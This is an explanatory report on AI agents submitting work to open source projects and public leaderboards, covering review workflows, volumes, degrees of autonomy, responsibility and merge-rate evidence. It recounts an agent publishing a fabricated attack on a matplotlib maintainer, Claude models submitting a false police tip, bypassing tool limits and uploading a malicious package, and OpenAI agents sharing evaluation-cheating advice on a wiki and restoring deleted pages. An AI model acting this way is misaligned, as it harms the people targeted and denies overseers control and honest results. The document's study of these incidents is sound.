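# AI agents acting autonomously in open source projects and on public leaderboards

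## How open source projects and public leaderboards accept outside work

Anyone may read, use, change and share the source code of open source software under a public licence. Project maintainers usually accept changes from strangers too. Organisers of public leaderboards also take outside work. They publish a set of tasks, let outsiders send in results, and rank computer systems by how well they do. Since 2025, AI agents have been sending work to both. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps, such as editing code and posting online, without a prompt for each one. The people who receive this work disagree about how much consideration it deserves and whether a human should have to approve it before it reaches them.

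### A pull request, from fork to upkeep

An open source project keeps its code in a repository, a folder that also stores the full history of changes. GitHub is the largest host of repositories. Only a project's maintainers can accept or refuse changes to the main copy. Others can propose a change by opening a pull request or report a bug by filing an issue.

GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the stages of a pull request. An outside contributor makes a fork (a copy of the repository under their own account), edits the code there and saves the edits as commits. The contributor then opens the pull request, where maintainers can compare the old and new code line by line and discuss the change. Automated checks build the software and run the project's tests. Reviewers comment, the contributor revises, and a maintainer merges the change once reviewers approve it and the required checks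 pass.

Even automated tests may need a person's approval to run, because they run a stranger's code on machines the project relies on. GitHub (2021) began requiring someone with write access to the repository to start the tests when a first-time contributor opens a pull request. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* advises reading the changes first, especially any edits to the files that control the tests. GitHub deletes runs that have waited more than 30 days for approval.

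Review can be quick. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of speed improvements written by coding agents, examines one pull request to the scheduling software Cal.com. A function that works out free time slots took about 6 seconds to handle hundreds of date ranges. The agent Devin replaced a slow nested loop with a faster lookup, added a performance test, and wrote in the description that the time had fallen to about 70 milliseconds. Devin opened the pull request at 01:51. Three minutes later a maintainer suggested tightening the new test's limit from two seconds to one. At 03:00 a second maintainer approved the change and the first merged it, though nobody in the thread reported repeating the measurement.

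The description of that pull request named someone at Cal.com as the person who had requested the work, so the project wanted it. Strangers can have a harder time. Qi and colleagues cite 2014 research in which most pull requests got a decision within a day, but also 2022 research in which contributors who abandoned a pull request most often blamed silence from the maintainers. Some projects now add an AI reviewer. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that these reviewers left comments but never approved anything on their own.

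Maintainers still have work to do on contributed code after the merge, the last stage in GitHub's list. If a change in the programming language breaks the code, or someone finds a security hole in it, the maintainers have to deal with it, and the contributor has no duty to come back. Merging a change therefore means agreeing to look after it, possibly for years, which is one reason a maintainer may refuse a change that works.

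Much of this labour is unpaid. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers, 60% of whom described themselves as unpaid hobbyists. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* divides that 60% into 44% who would appreciate money and 16% who did not want any. For 24% of those surveyed, maintenance was an explicit part of a salaried job, and 25% had some income from donations. Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers* puts the paid share at slightly over half, but it counts anyone who gets money for open source contributions from an employer or any other source, which is a looser test than asking maintainers whether they see themselves as hobbyists. Nearly three quarters of the respondents had full-time jobs, so the unpaid ones among them review strangers' code in their spare time.

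### A leaderboard entry

A leaderboard starts with a task set. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of 2,294 issues from GitHub, and many later coding benchmarks resemble it. In the run, the entrant's system receives the text of each issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a code change. The scorer, the program that turns an entry into a score, then applies the change and runs tests the system did not see. If the tests pass, the task counts as solved. The score is the percentage of tasks solved, so each issue is worth about 0.04 percentage points.

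The entrant then submits the answers, usually with a description of the system and a transcript, the step-by-step log of what it did. On many boards, the entrant does this through a pull request, by forking the organisers' repository, adding a folder of results and asking the organisers to merge it. The organisers check that the files are complete and the score comes out as stated, then add the entry to the board. Further checks vary a lot. Some organisers run the scorer themselves on every entry. Others accept the entrant's own score and read some of the transcripts, which matters because a system can sometimes raise its score without doing the task.

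Leaderboards divide the work differently from open source projects. Entrants are often companies that want a good score for a product announcement, and they pay for their own runs, while the organisers may be a university group with a small budget. Other boards are run as competitions. On *KernelBot*, a community platform launched in March 2025, people compete to write fast code for graphics chips, the hardware that runs most AI models. It received more than 25,000 submissions over its first two competitions. A small group of organisers cannot read that many programs closely, so on boards like this the scorer does nearly all the checking.

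### Agents, operators and harnesses

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and limits. It passes the model a task, runs the commands the model writes and returns the output, continuing until the model finishes or reaches a limit. The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and can stop it. In a typical job, the agent starts from a feature request in plain language, writes the code and the tests, runs them, tracks down bugs and prepares the pull request (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*).

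An agent needs no special interface to do any of this. Programmers do most of these things by typing text commands. The program git copies a repository, records commits and uploads them, and GitHub's own command-line tool opens pull requests and posts comments. An agent issues the same commands, logged in with credentials its operator supplied, and GitHub's servers receive the same requests they would get from a person.

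The agent may use the operator's own account or a separate one. Under GitHub's terms of service, in force since 27 April 2026, only a human may create an account, but that human may set up a "machine account" for automated tasks. Several people may direct a machine account, but its owner remains responsible for what it does.

The name on a pull request is weak evidence of who or what wrote it. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues had to identify agents by the traces they left. Devin posts from its own bot account. They recognised OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor by the names of the branches (working copies of the code) these tools create, and Anthropic's Claude Code by a line in the pull request that lists Claude as co-author. Anyone can rename a branch or delete that line, so counts made this way will miss some agents.

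On a leaderboard, an agent may be the system being ranked or a contestant's helper that writes and submits entries, and some agents are both.

### How much agents send

OpenAI's Codex opened more than 400,000 pull requests in open source repositories in less than two months after its release in May 2025, according to Chowdhury and colleagues, who cite AIDev, a research dataset of agents' pull requests. In September 2026 alone, agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests on GitHub, more than 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026). *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub considers its count a minimum because it covers only agents the company can detect. Merged pull requests of every kind reached 1.3 billion in the year to September 2026,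 up from 402 million two years earlier.

GitHub has had trouble keeping up with the surge in AI agents. In October 2025 it began a plan to expand its capacity tenfold, but by February 2026 it had concluded that it needed to prepare for thirty times the scale, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First’ as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*.

These totals, however, are a poor guide to how much agent work reaches volunteer maintainers. GitHub's activity figures generally include private repositories, where a company's staff use agents on the company's own code. Many public repositories are also one person's project. Of the 2.7 million agent pull requests in the version of AIDev that Qi and colleagues used, only 71,677, or under 3%, went to repositories with more than 100 stars, which are bookmarks that roughly measure popularity.

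Figures for public repositories alone are lower than GitHub's headline share. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 popular Python repositories, up to November 2025, and attributed 9,428 of them (about 4%) to agents. They had picked repositories where agents were already active, so the share across all popular Python projects was presumably smaller. Amplifying (2026) examined the 600 most recent public pull requests on GitHub in August 2026 and found a visible agent mark on 21%. That sample is small, comes from a single moment, and includes personal projects. Agents' share of pull requests to established projects has probably risen well past 4% since November 2025, with large differences between projects, because their output has grown so fast on GitHub as a whole.

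### The bots that came before

Automated pull requests are older than AI agents. Most software depends on other people's packages, and bots such as Dependabot and Renovate watch for new versions of them. When one comes out, the bot opens a pull request that raises the version number. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* reports that over 30 days in spring 2026, Dependabot opened about 403,000 pull requests and Renovate 120,000, while GitHub Copilot, the highest-ranking AI agent, opened 88,943.

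That last number is far smaller than the roughly 18 million agent-drafted pull requests that GitHub's figures imply for March. Some of the gap must come from private repositories. But Star History ranks bot accounts, so it would miss agents that work from their operators' accounts, and much of what agents write probably appears under a person's name.

Maintainers were never very fond of the older bots. Qi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wyrich and colleagues in which projects merged 37% of bot pull requests, against 73% of those from people. Another study from the same year found that projects declined a third of Dependabot's security updates, even though these fix known vulnerabilities. Maintainers also complained to researchers about noise from bots. These findings all concern simple programs, and the 37% should not be read as a forecast for agents, which differ from Dependabot in ways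 that matter to maintainers.

Dependabot only updates dependencies, so maintainers soon learn what to expect from its pull requests and can mostly rely on the tests. An AI agent will attempt whatever its operator asks for. Of the 1,262 agent-written speed improvements that Qi and colleagues examined, 46% involved a coordinated change to a group of related files, compared with 27% in an earlier collection of fixes by people. A reviewer has to understand the software's design to judge such a change.

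An agent can also respond to objections, whereas Dependabot obeys a few fixed commands and otherwise ignores what people write to it. The agent can reply with revised code, which is useful and more than many human contributors manage. It can also reply with three paragraphs on why the objection is mistaken, which takes its operator almost no effort but can take up a maintainer's evening.

Dependabot works in a repository because the maintainers switched it on, or at least left it on, and they can turn it off. An outside agent arrives because an operator elsewhere chose the project. The maintainers can close its pull request or block its account, but they cannot change its instructions or shut it down. This difference depends more on the operator than on the technology. For example, someone inside the project had asked for the Devin agent that sped up Cal.com.

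### Open entry and scarce checking

Projects and leaderboards could accept work from anyone partly because few people made the effort to submit it. Wiles, who sits on the steering council of the web framework Django, recalls in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* (2026) that the effort of contributing used to act as a natural filter. Django now automatically closes pull requests that do not follow its guidelines, with a note on what to fix. Agents remove most of the effort of submitting a bug fix or a benchmark result, while the number of people who can check submissions stays about the same.

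Many other people depend on the outcome. Open Source Initiative's *Participate in the 2026 State of Open Source Survey* cites a 2025 survey in which 96% of organisations had maintained or increased their use of open source. Hardly any of their staff will ever open a review thread. Someone who books a meeting through Cal.com relies on code whose speed nobody re-measured in public before the merge, and a company that chooses a model by its leaderboard rank probably hasn't read the transcripts. KernelBot's organisers designed the contests so that others could use the winning code unchanged to speed up popular AI models.

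## What it means for an agent to act on its own

Maintainers and agent users both use "autonomous" to describe very different arrangements. Someone at Cal.com asked Devin for a faster function, and Devin opened a pull request. In February 2026, an agent that nobody at the charting library matplotlib had invited chose an issue, submitted code, and then published an attack on the maintainer who rejected it. Both agents ran for a while without a person typing each step, but they differed in how much a person had decided beforehand.

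### Five decisions

A contribution to an open project involves at least five decisions: what task to do, which project to do it for, what the code and messages contain, when to post, and how to answer criticism. An agent makes a decision on its own when no person makes or approves it before it takes effect. Autonomy comes in degrees because an agent may make some of these decisions on its own and not others.

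| Arrangement | Task | Target project | Content | Moment of posting | Reply to criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person using AI help | Person | Person | Person, from a model's drafts | Person | Person |
| Agent whose posts a person approves | Person, at least by approving | Person, at least by approving | Agent drafts, person approves | Person | Agent drafts, person approves |
| Agent on an assigned job | Person | Person | Agent | Agent | Agent or person |
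| Standing agent | Agent, within a general brief | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

Devin at Cal.com seems to belong in the third row, since nothing in the thread suggests that anyone read the pull request before it appeared. The second row applies only if the operator actually reviews the drafts before approving them. An operator who clicks through forty drafts in five minutes is still leaving the decisions to the agent.

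Even an agent left running on its own works from instructions. The operator sets a general policy, such as fixing bugs in scientific software, and the agent decides what to do in each case. Much of the dispute over responsibility is about whether an operator who chooses the policy is also choosing its results.

Whether an agent acts on its own doesn't depend on who wrote the code. A programmer can submit a patch written entirely by a model and still have made all five decisions. Dependabot is nearly the opposite case, because no person writes or approves its posts, but a fixed rule determines all of them. GitHub's count of agent-drafted pull requests doesn't show how many of them a person read before sending. Someone who thinks maintainers should judge code regardless of who wrote it can still object to an agent that posts unasked.

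### The matplotlib case

The agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents released only a couple of weeks earlier. On 10 February 2026 it opened pull request #31132 at matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts.

The task came from an issue that Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, had written after noticing that a faster operation could replace a function for joining columns of numbers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts about the episode, Shambaugh says he spent longer describing the solution and running the benchmarks than the fix would have taken. He did so because the project keeps some easy issues so that beginners can learn to contribute by solving them.

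*First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's own blog, describes the agent's first attempt, a script that replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files. The automated build failed almost immediately because the replacement function handles arrays of some shapes differently. The pull request's description (crabby-rathbun, 2026) covers only "specific safe occurrences" of the function, so the agent evidently narrowed the change.

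The description also claimed a speed-up of 36%. The forum user nimble pointed out that the agent had copied this number from the benchmarks in the project's own issue, and that the number was mislabeled. The time fell by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, which is a speed-up of about 57%. In a second benchmark, the time fell by 24%.

Shambaugh closed the pull request because Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and the agent's online presence identified it as an OpenClaw agent. He also saw no point in giving a beginner's exercise to software that would not come back as a more experienced contributor. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to accept from anyone.

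After researching Shambaugh, the agent wrote and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name, and linked to it in the pull request thread. Shambaugh says the post contained obvious fabrications and was an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. An apology later appeared on the same blog, but the attack stayed up. Shambaugh then assembled the account's activity record, which shows actions at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack was published eight hours into that period. The agent kept sending code to other projects over the following days.

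About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally in places where someone had linked directly to its blog and readers had not seen his account or the full thread.

### The operator's account and the personality file

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In the statement that Shambaugh published, they described the agent as a kind of social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had given it its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, which protected their personal data. They also switched it between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

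The operator told the agent to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests. They had it set its own timed reminders to look for repositories, check for mentions of its name and respond to comments. They also told it to keep a blog, so that they could read about its work without getting messages. When it reported a comment on a pull request, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, when it passed on the angry reactions, they told it to "act more professional". They never explained why they then left it running.

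The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. But one clause of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A "not" is presumably missing, because the rest of the statement makes no sense otherwise, but the whole account depends on this clause.

An OpenClaw agent takes its character from a text file called SOUL.md, which its software supplies to the model at the start of each session. The default version encourages the agent to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help, and invites it to rewrite the file as it goes. MJ Rathbun's version opened with "Your [sic] a scientific programming God". It also instructed the agent to have strong opinions, support free speech, and push back against humans or AIs who tried to intimidate it. A section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibited being an asshole or leaking private information,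 and described everything else as "fair game".

The file contains no instruction to attack anyone, and none of the elaborate trickery, known as jailbreaking, that people use to get a model past its safety training. The blogger Theahura, whom Shambaugh quotes, called it a very tame configuration. But it has plenty about standing one's ground, and a rejected pull request is an obvious occasion to do so.

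### How likely it is that the agent acted alone

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI.

He gives many reasons for the 75% figure. The blog and the GitHub account were active before the quarrel, and an agent can do everything involved through GitHub's command-line tool. The research and the long posts came too fast for someone working by hand. Their style was typical of AI text, whereas the operator's statement had spelling mistakes, rambled more and used a different kind of apostrophe. The agent had commented that corrective guidance came only after the incident. Nobody had much reason to expect the story to spread. A troll would be unlikely to apologize and then stop attacking, and the attack stayed up after the apology, which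 suggests that nobody was monitoring the blog.

This 75% covers two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative file, which would make the attack a predictable result of neglect, or the agent may have made the file combative through its own edits. The misspelled lines about being a God and about the "1st ammendment" sound like a person wrote them. But many other lines read like AI writing, and the operator said they did not know when "Don't stand down" and the free speech line had entered the file. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could have picked up some of the ideas there. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote a few of the lines and the agent added others.

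Shambaugh bases his 20% mostly on how little anyone can verify. The operator is anonymous, apologised half-heartedly, waited six days and may have invented the file. The only public logs are of the activity on GitHub, and the operator could have messaged the agent at any time in the 59 hours, perhaps to get attention. Someone also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story taking off. That would be a motive, though Shambaugh suspects unrelated opportunists. For the last 5%, he notes that nothing like this had happened before, and that a Tsinghua University study estimated that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from humans posing as bots.

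The 5 percent estimate for a human impostor looks sound, because the speed, style and round-the-clock activity all count against one. But the same evidence does little to distinguish an agent acting alone from an agent whose operator typed one angry sentence at the right moment, since both would leave nearly the same record on GitHub. The 75 to 20 split between those two possibilities is much less certain, because it rests mainly on an anonymous operator's word, the agent's own confused comments, and guesses about motive.

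Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people assume whether the operator ordered the attack, because either way personalised harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. That may be right for a target, but the answer affects where the case belongs on the scale. By the operator's account, MJ Rathbun was a standing agent in every column, because it chose the issue, the project, the words, the timing and the reply. If the operator did order the attack, the agent still chose the pull request alone, but a person made the decision that did the harm, so the same agent can belong in different rows for two acts on the same day.

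### Acts that no operator wanted

In several cases from 2026, the operator was a known company with no motive for what its agents did. These cases involved public websites and services, mostly outside open source, but the people affected were in a position much like a maintainer's.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude models running commands on an outside server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassing limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude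 works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

In the best-documented example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned on 18 July to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, with a form for tips. The model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the site gave no description. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached an investigator. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they called the delay unacceptable.

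Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions." The model had been told to make up tasks on web pages that nobody had looked at in advance, and when a page has a form, filling it in and submitting it is a fairly obvious task to make up. Persistence explains this case poorly, since nothing was blocking the model.

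In a second group of incidents, the agents had been given a false description of their surroundings. Anthropic disclosed four cases in July and September in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in one of the four cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers install other people's code. Anthropic did not treat the false description as a full excuse, because it judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

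From the operator's side, these tests seem to rank low on the scale, because people had chosen the task and what they believed was a sealed target, and nobody thought anything was being posted publicly. But an operator can be wrong about which decisions an agent can make.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, as was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model's safeguards against hacking were off for the test, so this rate is not an estimate of how often released models would do the same. It does suggest that such behaviour is not a fluke when a capable agent has an open connection and a hard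 goal.

The largest case by volume involved OpenAI's agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents there, under more than 3,700 names, and about 18,000 including other sites. The agents were working on evaluation tasks for OpenAI and used the pages as a message board to share answers and advice on cheating. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) gives a lower count of more than 15,000 edits and says the activity lasted roughly two months. SiliconANGLE dates the first successful post to 24 May and the last edits to 22 June, a span of about four weeks.

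Nobody seems to have wanted this. Sydney Von Arx, who leads Nightingale, told TechSpot it was "extremely unlikely" that OpenAI did. OpenAI classed the episode as misalignment, meaning that an AI system failed to follow human intentions. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting pages, and the agents put up backups. Visits from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found the activity and shut it down.

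OpenAI publicly confirmed the episode only in September, after Reuters had reported it. The company said it had treated misalignment largely as a matter for research publications. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

### Who answers for the act

The parties with some control over MJ Rathbun were its operator, the companies whose models it used, the makers of OpenClaw, and GitHub, which hosted both the pull request and the agent's blog. What each should be held responsible for depends on what it controlled and what it could reasonably have foreseen.

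The operator had the most control. They supplied the accounts, the brief and the blog, could read or change the personality file, and could switch the agent off. They probably couldn't have foreseen that particular post about that person, but an agent with orders to publish often, answer critics unaided and never back down was likely to end up in a public row with some maintainer. After the post went up, the operator didn't need foresight, because the agent reported the bad reaction to them. They replied with a remark about professionalism and let it run. GitHub's rule on machine accounts also makes the owner responsible, though the current terms came into force only after the attack.

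Model developers decide in training what a model will refuse to write, and they know generally that people will connect their models to agents. Shambaugh notes that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an attack when someone asks through their websites. Whichever model MJ Rathbun was using did not refuse. Its developer would have had trouble seeing what the agent was doing overall, because the operator had spread the work across several companies. If someone runs an openly downloadable model on their own computer, the developer sees none of its activity. Developers are therefore answerable for how readily a model does harm in general, but much less for a particular post.

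In most of the other cases, the developer, Anthropic or OpenAI, was also the operator. It had trained the model, set the task and held the logs. Even then, safeguards can be missed when two organisations share control. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the open connection in the cybersecurity tests to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Either organisation could have checked the connection. Anthropic has since built a monitor that watches for models probing or escaping a test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

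OpenClaw's makers chose the defaults, so an agent that can rewrite its own personality and publish to the web without waiting for approval is working as designed. A reader of Shambaugh's blog, who is building a competing framework and so has an interest, argued that the personality file was the only safety layer. That seems a fair description of this installation. Dania Durnas of Aikido Security, whom Shambaugh quotes, thought that making OpenClaw fully safe was a lost cause, because "It's only useful when it's dangerous". The makers had no way to foresee a quarrel at matplotlib, but they could have expected that some users would start an agent and stop watching it. They could have required approval by default and still let users turn it off.

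GitHub could suspend the account or take down the blog, but it could not see the operator's instructions and had little reason to single out this account before the attack. Its responsibility grows once someone complains. The same is true of PyPI and of the people who run a little-used wiki, though a volunteer moderator can do far less than GitHub. The moderator's deletions at DseWiki did not stop the activity. The researchers think OpenAI stopped it within about a day of noticing.

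One objection to holding the operator mainly responsible is that a person who barely supervises an agent has not chosen the harm it does. If their account is true, MJ Rathbun's operator picked neither the target nor the words. Their file was mild, and other people presumably run agents on similar files without incident. Blame normally depends on choice, so it seems harsh to treat someone who set up a hobby coding project as the author of a smear.

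The agent itself posted a version of this argument. It wrote that an operator, unlike an employer, can do little with a misbehaving agent except add a note to its instructions, and that a boss who gives guidance only afterwards is less responsible. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused, and both points are backwards. An operator can shut an agent down, withdraw its passwords or make it ask before posting, which is more control than any employer has over an employee. And a boss who gave no warning beforehand usually bears more responsibility.

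The human version of the objection is better, because an operator who ordered the attack would deserve harsher judgement than one who never read it. That is why the soft split between 75% and 20% matters. But the operator chose not to supervise the agent, repeatedly telling it "dont ask me", and reading the post before it went up would have taken about five minutes. One commenter on Shambaugh's post mocked the defence as "I only pulled the trigger, but didn't look". Another thought it was closer to leaving a gun where a monkey could find it. The second comparison fits the evidence better, and people would still hold the gun's owner responsible.

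The objection also gets weaker with time. In February 2026 an operator could say with some justification that nobody had seen an agent do this. Anyone who now gives an agent a public account, a combative character and no supervision has been warned that it might do the same.

Besides taking the blame, whoever answers for an agent's act has to stop the agent, correct what it published and tell the people affected. Shambaugh contrasts the agent with the news site Ars Technica, which covered his story using quotations that AI had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the fault, its reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to be angry with. For companies, some of these duties are becoming law. Nolan notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within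 two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki. No US law required one. The EU rule covers model developers, though, and would not apply to a hobbyist running OpenClaw.

All of this assumes that someone can find the operator. MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous even after coming forward. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the volunteer group Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were small, and much of the evidence lacked independent confirmation. On most of the newly found sites, the volunteers could read what the agents had written but could not tell who was running the agents. Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make their operators liable and traceable,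 and require platforms to enforce both. Without such rules, the people who run the affected sites are left to deal with the consequences of what agents do there.

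## When a submission counts as a useful contribution

Arguments about AI contributions often rely mainly on the share of agents' pull requests that projects merge. A merge shows only that someone with authority over the code accepted the change, not that the change works or that the project needed it. A project may also reject a change that works and that it needed.

Qi and colleagues describe a pull request to GitButler, an application that looked up the user's name and email again for every branch it displayed. Copilot wrote a service that stores the results for 30 seconds, with a test that the second lookup uses the stored copy. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the application already had a cache that could probably do this. By contrast, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, opened a pull request with a Codex fix meant to save the results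 of a slow calculation, and merged it four minutes later. But for decoded audio the new code never saves anything, so the calculation still runs every time.

A useful contribution is one that the project wanted, that does what its description says and keeps doing it, and that is worth the time it takes to review. People confuse four properties of a submission. It passes the tests if the automated checks find no fault in it, and it is merged if a maintainer accepts it. It lasts if nobody has to undo or repair it soon afterwards. It is wanted if the maintainers asked for the change, or would have agreed to it if someone had asked before doing the work. Most of the evidence is about test results and merges because researchers can count those easily.

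### Code that passes the tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' judgments. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three Python projects whose issues are used in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that people had checked by hand. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. All but 31 of the model patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

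The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had previously merged them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't fix the bug.

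The study is good evidence about the tests but weaker evidence about what agents can do, because each model had a single attempt, whereas the human patches had already been reviewed and revised. METR did ask the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. It expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems, and it does not claim that agents can't satisfy a maintainer.

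Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in a pull request often check for one particular solution, so they may reject a different one that works just as well. To check for this, METR showed its maintainers the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. The check was small, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

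FrontierCode is a newer benchmark designed to grade what maintainers care about. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They wrote criteria for correctness, test quality, style and keeping to the scope of the task. A solution that fails a blocking criterion gets zero, and any other gets a weighted sum of the criteria it meets. The second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), came out on 27 October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those of version 1.1, and every model scored lower on it.

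| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best in the company's comparison. A solution can clear every blocker and still lose points for style, so these scores are not the share of solutions that a maintainer would merge. The share that clears the blockers must be at least as high as the score, and could be much higher. Cognition also makes Devin, so it is grading its competitors. Still, this is the best available evidence on how close current models come to a maintainer's standard, which they evidently still miss often on large tasks.

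### How many requests projects merge

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code, in 157 projects between February and April 2025, with 567 that the same developers made to the same projects without an agent. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code requests and 91.0% of the others. Among merged requests, 54.9% of the Claude Code ones went in without revision, compared with 58.5% of the others. Multiplying these rates gives the share of all requests that were merged without revision, about 46% with Claude Code and 53% without an agent.

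Nearly half of the Claude Code pull requests that needed revision had bugs to fix. Others needed changes to documentation, structure or style. The amount of revision was about the same as for human pull requests.

Comparing Claude Code requests with human requests by the same authors is sensible, but it restricts the sample to people who had other work in the project. Watanabe and colleagues dropped 176 Claude Code requests because they couldn't find enough human requests by the same authors to match them. A first-time contributor would be hard to match this way.

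Most of the larger studies draw on AIDev, the dataset of agents' pull requests mentioned earlier. Its August 2025 version has 932,791 pull requests from five agents. Researchers mostly use the subset from repositories with more than 100 stars, which has 33,596 requests in 2,807 repositories. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) calculates merge rates in this subset for each agent and type of task. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subset but leaves out requests that were still open. The table gives Rahman's rates first and Nakashima's in the last column.

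| Agent | Documentation | New features | Bug fixes | Average over task types | Closed requests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 92% | 81% | 82% | 83% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 74% | 60% | 68% | 67% | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 75% | 57% | 57% | 66% | 71.3% |
| Devin | 71% | 54% | 43% | 55% | 55.5% |
| Copilot | 61% | 38% | 42% | 45% | 55.0% |

Documentation changes are often merged, probably because mistakes in them are easy to see and rarely break anything. Speed improvements had the lowest merge rate for every agent except Claude Code, which had submitted only three of them. Pull requests from people in Nakashima's data had a merge rate of 82.6%, slightly below Codex's.

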